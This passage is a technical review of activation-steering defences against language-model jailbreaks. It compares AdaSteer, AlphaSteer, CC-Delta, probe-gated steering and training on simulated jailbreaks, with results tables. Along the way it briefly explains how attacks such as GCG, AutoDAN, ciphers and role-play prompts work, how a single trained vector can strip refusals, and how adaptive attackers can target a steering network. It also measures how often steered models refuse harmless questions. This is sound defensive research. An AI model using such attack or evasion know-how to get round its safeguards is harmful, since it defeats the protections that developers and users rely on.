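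ASTRA had the lowest attack success rates, but its source data doesn't fully explain them. ASTRA also adjusts the strength of steering to each input and measures activations relative to an average activation (calibration). When Wang, Wang and Zhang removed calibration but kept the vector from adversarial images, the success rates in Qwen2-VL rose to between 24.6% and 72.7%, which was worse than the refusal pairs at three of the four pixel limits. When they kept calibration but built the vector from the whole image instead of the selected tokens, the rates were between 22.7% and 47.3%. The low rates therefore depended on both the careful contrast and the better steering rule. Testing refusal pairs with ASTRA's rule would have shown how much the images themselves contributed.

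### Vectors from a single prompt

Varied prompts aren't always necessary. Researchers can train a steering vector on a single prompt instead of averaging over many. They start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent until adding it makes a chosen reply to that prompt much more likely, or the usual reply much less likely. Some of these vectors have carried over widely. For example, a vector trained to stop a model from refusing one harmful request can stop it from refusing most others.

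This is possible because the search, unlike a difference in means, selects only for changes that affect the reply, so it tends to find directions that the model's later layers use. If the model uses much the same direction to refuse many kinds of request, one request can be enough to find it. Wollschläger and colleagues used a similar search on a large mixture of prompts.

How well a single-prompt vector transfers depends heavily on the prompt. Some of these vectors work on nearly everything and others on very little, and researchers need a few extra prompts to tell them apart. Varied prompts are therefore useful for checking a vector even when they aren't needed to build one. The refusal vectors that transfer widely also remove refusals of plain requests. Making a model refuse requests disguised by an unfamiliar jailbreak, without refusing harmless ones, is a harder test.

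## Does steering that adapts to each input stop unseen attacks?

A fixed steering vector strong enough to stop most jailbreaks can also make a model refuse most harmless questions. As a baseline for its own method, *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added one refusal vector at one strength to three chat models under seven attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The models refused more than 99% of the jailbreaks on average. But with the vector added, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 92.4%, and Gemma 2 9B answered 6%, down from 82%. Qwen2.5 7B still answered 71.6%, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%.

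Adaptive methods try to steer jailbroken requests strongly and harmless ones very little. They have to use the activation to tell the two apart, so they may steer a jailbreak too weakly if it is unlike those used to build the method.

### Where attacks lie along the refusal direction

Jailbreaks also differ from one another in how much steering they need. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, built a refusal direction $d_R$ from harmful requests alone: the mean activation on those the model refused, minus the mean $\mu$ on those it answered. They then measured how far along this direction each prompt's activation $h$ lies:

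$$p_R = (h - \mu) \cdot d_R$$

A negative position means the activation is further from refusal than that of a typical harmful request that the model answers. The more negative the position, the more of the vector it took to make the model refuse, and the relationship was nearly linear.

The table shows the average positions of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered without steering, and the strengths that AdaSteer then assigned to them. AIM tells the model to play an amoral character. Cipher writes the request in code, Jailbroken uses encodings such as Base64, and Multilingual translates the request into languages with little training data. ReNeLLM hides the request in a task such as improving a program. The last three rows cover harmless prompts.

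| Prompts | Position along refusal direction | Refusal strength | Position along second direction | Compliance strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| Cipher | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 |
| AIM | −71.8 | −0.21 | −17.5 | 0.02 |
| Multilingual | −68.9 | 0.17 | −14.7 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 |
| Jailbroken | −63.8 | 0.14 | −15.4 | 0.05 |
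| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| AlpacaEval | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| OKTest | −45.6 | 0.08 | 15.0 | 0.30 |
| XSTest | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

The steering strength that suits GCG is only about a third of the strength used against AutoDAN. Raising it for every prompt would stop AutoDAN but steer harmless prompts much more strongly than necessary. A prompt's position along the refusal direction isn't enough to choose the right strength, because harmless prompts lie between GCG and the other attacks.

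The negative refusal strength for AIM is probably a misprint for 0.21. A negative strength would push the model away from refusing, but the steered model refused every AIM prompt.

### AdaSteer's second direction

AdaSteer uses a second direction, $d_H$, to separate harmless prompts from jailbreaks. It is the mean activation on harmless OR-Bench questions that the model answered, minus the mean on harmful requests that it answered. Because the model answered both groups, refusal largely cancels out. The paper calls this the harmfulness direction, although it points towards harmless prompts. In the table, positions along $d_H$ are negative for every attack and positive for every harmless collection.

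AdaSteer turns the two positions into two strengths and steers with both:

$$\lambda_R = w_R\, p_R + b_R, \qquad \lambda_H = w_H\, p_H + b_H, \qquad h' = h + \lambda_R v_R + \lambda_H v_H$$

Here $p_H$ is the position along $d_H$, and $v_R$ is the refusal vector. To set $w_R$ and $b_R$, the researchers found how much of $v_R$ made the model refuse each harmful request it had answered. To set $w_H$ and $b_H$, they found how much of $v_H$ made the model again answer each harmless question it now wrongly refused. The formula is a straight line with the strengths capped at both ends, although they describe the fit as logistic regression.

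GCG prompts and ordinary AlpacaEval instructions receive almost the same push towards refusal (0.08 and 0.09), but the push towards compliance is 0.01 for GCG, compared with 0.22 for AlpacaEval.

The published formula for AdaSteer's compliance vector is $v_H = d_R\, d_R^{\top} d_H$, which is $d_R$ multiplied by a number. Both pushes therefore run along the refusal direction, $d_R$, and $d_H$ determines only how far the second one pushes back. This makes AdaSteer closer to steering with one vector at a well-chosen strength than to steering in two directions.

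The method raised the average share of jailbreaks refused from 38% to 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 41% to 92% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 30% to 86% in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen answered fewer harmless questions that sound alarming, down from 95% to 91%, while the other two models answered more. Without the compliance vector, Llama refused about as many jailbreaks but answered only 74% of these harmless questions, compared with 98% when the vector was included.

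Most of the attack types were new to the method. The directions came from plain requests, including as few as 5 harmful ones that Gemma answered and 15 that Llama answered. The researchers then adjusted the strengths on four role-play jailbreaks from a public website. AIM is another role-play jailbreak from that website, so it isn't a strong test of transfer. Ciphers, translations and GCG suffixes are very different from role-play, and the results on them are more impressive. The three models refused none of the Cipher prompts before steering and 75% to 88% afterwards. The requests inside the jailbreaks were less new because they came from AdvBench, which also supplied source prompts for the directions.

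None of these attacks was designed to get around AdaSteer. An attacker who knew the rule could search for wording that moves a harmful request towards the harmless end of $d_H$, which would weaken the net push towards refusal. In Qwen, jailbreaks and harmless prompts were already close together along that direction, and the researchers credit the further tuning for the good results on that model.

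### AlphaSteer's constraint and regression

AlphaSteer has no explicit rule for strengths. It multiplies each activation by its learned matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result at strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix has to make $\Delta h$ close to zero for harmless activations and close to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones.

Sheng and colleagues deal with the harmless prompts first. They collect activations on 14,000 of them as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and look for directions in which these activations barely extend. Such directions make up the null space of $H_b$. To find them, they compute $H_b H_b^{\top}$ and keep its eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the matrix

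$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$$

deletes everything else from an activation. Writing $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$ then ensures that harmless activations like those in $H_b$ produce almost no steering, whatever $\tilde{\Delta}$ is.

The second step fits $\tilde{\Delta}$ to activations on 2,000 harmful prompts, the columns of $H_m$. With $R$ for a matrix that repeats $r$ once for each prompt, the regression minimises

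$$\lVert \tilde{\Delta} P H_m - R \rVert^2 + a \lVert \tilde{\Delta} P \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the matrix to map each harmful activation close to $r$. The second keeps the matrix small so that it doesn't overfit the training prompts, and $a$ sets the weight of this second term.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and all harmless training prompts lie along the first axis, for example at (1,0) and (3,0). The null space is the second axis, so $P$ turns (2,2) into (0,2). If (2,2) is a harmful training prompt, the regression maps (0,2) to $r$. Every activation then gets a push of $r$ times half its second number, which is zero for the harmless training prompts. But a new jailbreak at (3,0.5) gets only a quarter of the intended push, and a new kind of harmless prompt at (1,2) gets all of it.

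The constraint is also only approximate with real activations. Because there are more harmless prompts than dimensions, few directions, if any, are completely unused, so the researchers treat a fixed share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero.

In the paper's tests, AlphaSteer kept most of the fixed vector's protection with only a small part of its side effects. On average, Llama 3.1 refused 92% of jailbreaks, up from 48%. Qwen2.5 refused 97%, up from 21%, and Gemma 2 refused 98%, up from 25%. The share of harmless XSTest questions answered fell by only 1 to 3 points. Llama was still weak against Cipher, refusing 63% of those prompts.

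It's unclear whether these tests involve unseen attacks, because half of the harmful training prompts came from JailbreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks. Sheng and colleagues removed jailbreaks similar to their test prompts but don't list which attack families remained. Chen and colleagues controlled which families were in the training data and found much worse protection against new ones. The attacks in the original tests also weren't designed to target AlphaSteer's matrix.

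### CC-Delta and sparse features

Another approach is to choose the vector more carefully instead of varying it by input. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced CC-Delta, which looks for the specific features of an activation that a jailbreak changes.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Joad and colleagues used. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation:

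$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The smallest autoencoder in the study has about 65,000 features. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, so that changing a few features disturbs less than changing the whole activation.

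CC-Delta compares a harmful request by itself with the same request inside a jailbreak template. For each pair, it averages each feature over the request's tokens, leaving out the template's, and subtracts the jailbroken average from the plain one. It then drops features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect templates in general, and uses a statistical test to keep those that shift consistently in one direction. It ranks the remaining features by the size of their typical shift relative to its spread.

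To steer, CC-Delta adds the average shift $\delta$ back to the highest-ranked features only. The method can look input-dependent, because it encodes each activation, changes some features and decodes the result. But the decoder is linear apart from a constant, and the method restores whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so everything that depends on the input cancels:

$$h' = h + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}(m \odot \delta)$$

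Here $m$ is 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Every input gets the same vector at the same strength.

Assogba and colleagues selected the features using five templates, mostly role-play prompts. They held out seven attacks: a template that presents the request as examples in JSON, a method that splits up the request, and five ways of rewording it to be persuasive. In all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better on the held-out attacks than an ordinary difference-in-means vector built from the same data. This is evidence that a fixed vector can transfer from templates to reworded requests. It also fits the earlier suggestion that contrasting plain and jailbroken versions of a request makes a better defence.

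Both the contrast and the choice of features mattered. Removing both the token matching and the statistical test made the steered Llama 3.1 8B safe but nearly useless. Token matching didn't help an ordinary vector, because adding more of the vector no longer improved safety once matching was used.

Steering mainly harmed instruction following, which got worse roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. General knowledge was mostly unaffected. The main comparison doesn't measure refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, so the loss of usefulness can't be compared with AdaSteer's or AlphaSteer's. For each allowed loss of usefulness, the comparison also uses the number of features and the steering strength that gave the best safety. The curves therefore show what a developer could achieve with the right settings, but a developer facing an unknown attack would have to guess them.

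CC-Delta also did better than the ordinary vector against PAIR, which rewrote its prompts for up to twenty rounds. PAIR can adjust a prompt after a refusal, but it has no access to the steering vector and doesn't search for ways around it.

### Steering only after a probe detects harm

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, September 2026) uses a probe to determine whether to steer at all. The probe scores each prompt once, and if the score passes a threshold, the method applies a refusal vector throughout the reply. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged, so steering affects harmless prompts only when the probe wrongly flags them.

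Their main model is Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. They trained the probe on harmful and harmless prompts, and wrapped both kinds in jailbreak templates so that it couldn't just learn to recognise the templates. On prompts matched for wording, the probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99% of the time. When they left the hardest XSTest category out of training, the figure for that category fell to 78%. Balancing the training data therefore didn't remove the weak transfer that affects other probes.

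Steering reduced the success rate of a prefix attack on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. However, the training prompts included jailbreak templates, so this result doesn't clearly show that steering stops attacks in a new format.

The vector added nothing to the defence beyond what the probe provided. Bosco and Srinivasan compared their method with a rule that returns a stock refusal whenever the same probe fires, and the two performed equally well. They present the steering mainly as evidence about where models represent refusal. A developer could use the simpler rule, and either defence depends on whether the probe detects the attack.

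In another test, an attacker optimised a suffix against the defended model. On Falcon-Mamba, the probe still flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the defence. The 15% rate means the suffixes weren't very effective on this model to begin with. The same kind of attack weakened the probe on a transformer, the architecture behind most chat models.

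### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

AlphaSteer needs examples of attacks, and a developer can't collect examples of ones nobody has invented yet. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this problem by generating jailbreak-like activations without using any jailbreak prompts.

One search for steering vectors starts with plain harmful requests that the model refuses. It finds vectors that, when added at an early layer, cause a large change at a later layer. The change must be similar across prompts, and the vectors must differ from one another. The search does not select for harmful answers, but many of the vectors produce them. Of 512 vectors, an average of 267 per prompt produced answers with a StrongREJECT score above 50% in Mistral-v2-7B, compared with 185 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 148 in Llama-3-8B. The other vectors had different effects, and some left the refusal in place.

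If $h_r$ is the activation on a refused request and $v$ is one of these vectors, scaled to length one, the simulated jailbreak is

$$h_{\text{sim}} = h_r + Rv$$

A push of small size $R$ may leave the refusal unchanged, while a very large one produces nonsense. Chen and colleagues choose a range of $R$ where the model's response has begun to depart from a linear prediction but the text still makes sense.

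### A field of steering directions

The defence doesn't have one vector to add. A small neural network assigns a number $f(h)$ to every activation, which works like height on a map. Training makes refused requests high and everything else lower. To steer, the method repeatedly takes a small step uphill:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ differs from point to point, so both the direction and the strength of the steering depend on the activation. The method takes 20 steps. With the step size used for Mistral, $\eta = 0.2$, an activation moves about 4 units if the gradient has length 1 throughout, but only 0.2 units if it has length 0.05.

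Training therefore tries to make the ground flat around harmless prompts and steep around jailbreaks. With $h_b$ for harmless activations, $h_-$ for harmless and simulated activations together, and $G$ for a penalty on gradients longer than 1, the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[f(h_-)] - \mathbb{E}[f(h_r)] + 100\,G + 100\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(h_b)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(h_{\text{sim}})\rVert^2$$

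The first two terms give refused requests higher values than everything else. The fourth term flattens the function around harmless activations, and its large weight makes this a priority. The last term rewards a steep slope around simulated jailbreaks.

Training alternates between attack and defence. The attack step adjusts the vectors $v$ to find simulated jailbreaks where the network's output is still too flat for steering to work. The defence step then updates the network to make its output steeper there. Without the attack step, safety improved more slowly on Llama and levelled off at a worse score. Protection was also worse when the researchers simulated only activations that make a reply begin with words like "Sure, here is", probably because real jailbreaks are more varied.

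Chen and colleagues explain the gains by coverage, which is how much of a simulated activation lies along the ten main directions in which an attack family's real jailbreak activations vary. Coverage rose during training as StrongREJECT scores fell. But the measure uses only the 20 simulated activations that best match each family, so it can rise even if most of the others look nothing like real attacks. The paper presents coverage as an aid to interpretation, not as proof of the cause.

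### Results on six attack families

The next table gives each model's average StrongREJECT score over the GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP and FewShot attacks, and the share of borderline harmless OR-Bench questions it refused. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Measure | No steering | AlphaSteer | Simulated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | StrongREJECT | 14.93 | 5.38 | 4.01 |
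| Llama-3-8B | Harmless refused | 7.4 | 24.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-v2-7B | StrongREJECT | 59.72 | 5.86 | 5.26 |
| Mistral-v2-7B | Harmless refused | 1.7 | 25.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 33.27 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmless refused | 4.6 | 25.5 | 23.3 |

On Mistral, Chen and colleagues matched this version of AlphaSteer without using any of the six attack families it had trained on. For unseen attacks, the better comparison is with AlphaSteer trained on GCG alone, which had an average score of 32.3% on the other five families. The new method's average on those five is 4.9%, the strongest result so far for steering against attack families missing from the training data.

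The figures that the paper calls attack success rates are average StrongREJECT scores. The paper describes them as mostly below 5%, but 8 of the 18 combinations of model and attack are above 5%, and the highest is 7.10%.

The attacks did influence one setting, the number of steps. Chen and colleagues chose 20 after comparing HarmBench scores and over-refusal for step counts from 2 to 64. More steps always made the models safer and increased over-refusal, but the extra safety became small beyond about 16 to 32 steps. A somewhat different number probably wouldn't have changed the main result.

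Over-refusal is a bigger concern. After steering, Mistral refused about one in five borderline questions from OR-Bench, up from one in sixty. The rate may be higher on borderline questions from other sources, because 500 harmless training prompts also came from OR-Bench. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and maths fell by at most 4 points.

The simulated jailbreaks may matter more than the flexible field. On Mistral, Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with a single linear step like AlphaSteer's. This raised the GCG score from 7.10% to 8.11%, the PAIR score from 6.31% to 7.75%, and over-refusal by about 3 points. If the linear version trained on the same simulated activations, as the comparison implies, better training data made most of the difference, and a developer might get much of the benefit from a simpler method.

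Chen and colleagues expect attacks in ciphers or Base64 to be harder to simulate, since adding a vector to a plain request may never produce similar activations. Their six attack families include neither kind. AdaSteer stopped most Cipher prompts without training on any, so steering can stop at least some of these attacks.

### An attacker who can see the steering

The tests on six families don't show how the defence performs when someone optimises an attack against it. Chen and colleagues tested this with two adaptive versions of GCG on Mistral. In the first, the attacker searches for a suffix that makes the steered model begin a harmful answer. In the second, the attacker can also read the steering network and favours suffixes that put the activation on flat ground, where steering is weak. With $s$ for the suffix and $L_{\text{target}}(s)$ for how unlikely the harmful answer is, the second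 attack minimises

$$L_{\text{target}}(s) + \lVert \nabla f(h(s)) \rVert^2$$

| Setting | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 63.34% |
| Steering, ordinary GCG | 7.10% |
| Steering, adaptive GCG | 12.55% |
| Steering, adaptive GCG that also targets the steering network | 15.54% |

The most informed attacker more than doubled the score against the steered model, but the result was still only a quarter of the score without steering. So the defence still helps when the attacker knows how it works, at least against this attack.

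The search probably didn't find the best suffixes, though. The first adaptive attack ended with an average loss of 0.96, and the second with 0.82. The second attack's loss includes an extra term that can't be negative, so its average $L_{\text{target}}$ was at most 0.82. The first attack therefore missed suffixes that would have met its own goal better. A longer search could raise both scores.

The adaptive test also covers only one model and one kind of attack, GCG, which needs access to the model's weights. Users of a commercial service don't have that access. The test doesn't include versions of PAIR and TAP that target the steered model, which would be a more relevant threat in that setting.

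### How well the results agree between papers

Chen and colleagues independently tested AlphaSteer by retraining it on their own data. It again worked well on attacks from its training data but caused more over-refusal than Sheng and colleagues reported. Part of this gap probably comes from OR-Bench's borderline questions. Chen and colleagues were also promoting a rival method and may not have tuned AlphaSteer as carefully as its developers did.

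Results for earlier steering methods agree less closely between the AdaSteer and AlphaSteer papers. The papers share three authors, and both tested two of these methods, Surgical and CAST, on Gemma 2 9B. Surgical removes the part of a refusal vector that causes false refusals. CAST steers only when an activation resembles those of known harmful prompts. Both papers applied the attacks to 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks refused.

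| Method | Attack | Zhao, Guo and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | AIM | 6 | 0 |
| No steering | AutoDAN | 31 | 5 |
| Surgical | AIM | 99 | 2 |
| Surgical | AutoDAN | 100 | 1 |
| CAST | AIM | 8 | 91 |
| CAST | AutoDAN | 35 | 74 |

Surgical looks nearly perfect in the first paper and useless in the second, while CAST does much better in the second than in the first. The unsteered model's results differ far less between the papers, so the attacks alone probably don't explain these gaps. They more likely come from how each team set up the earlier methods, including their layers and strengths. Rankings of steering defences are therefore weak evidence unless someone other than the developers has tuned all the methods with equal care.
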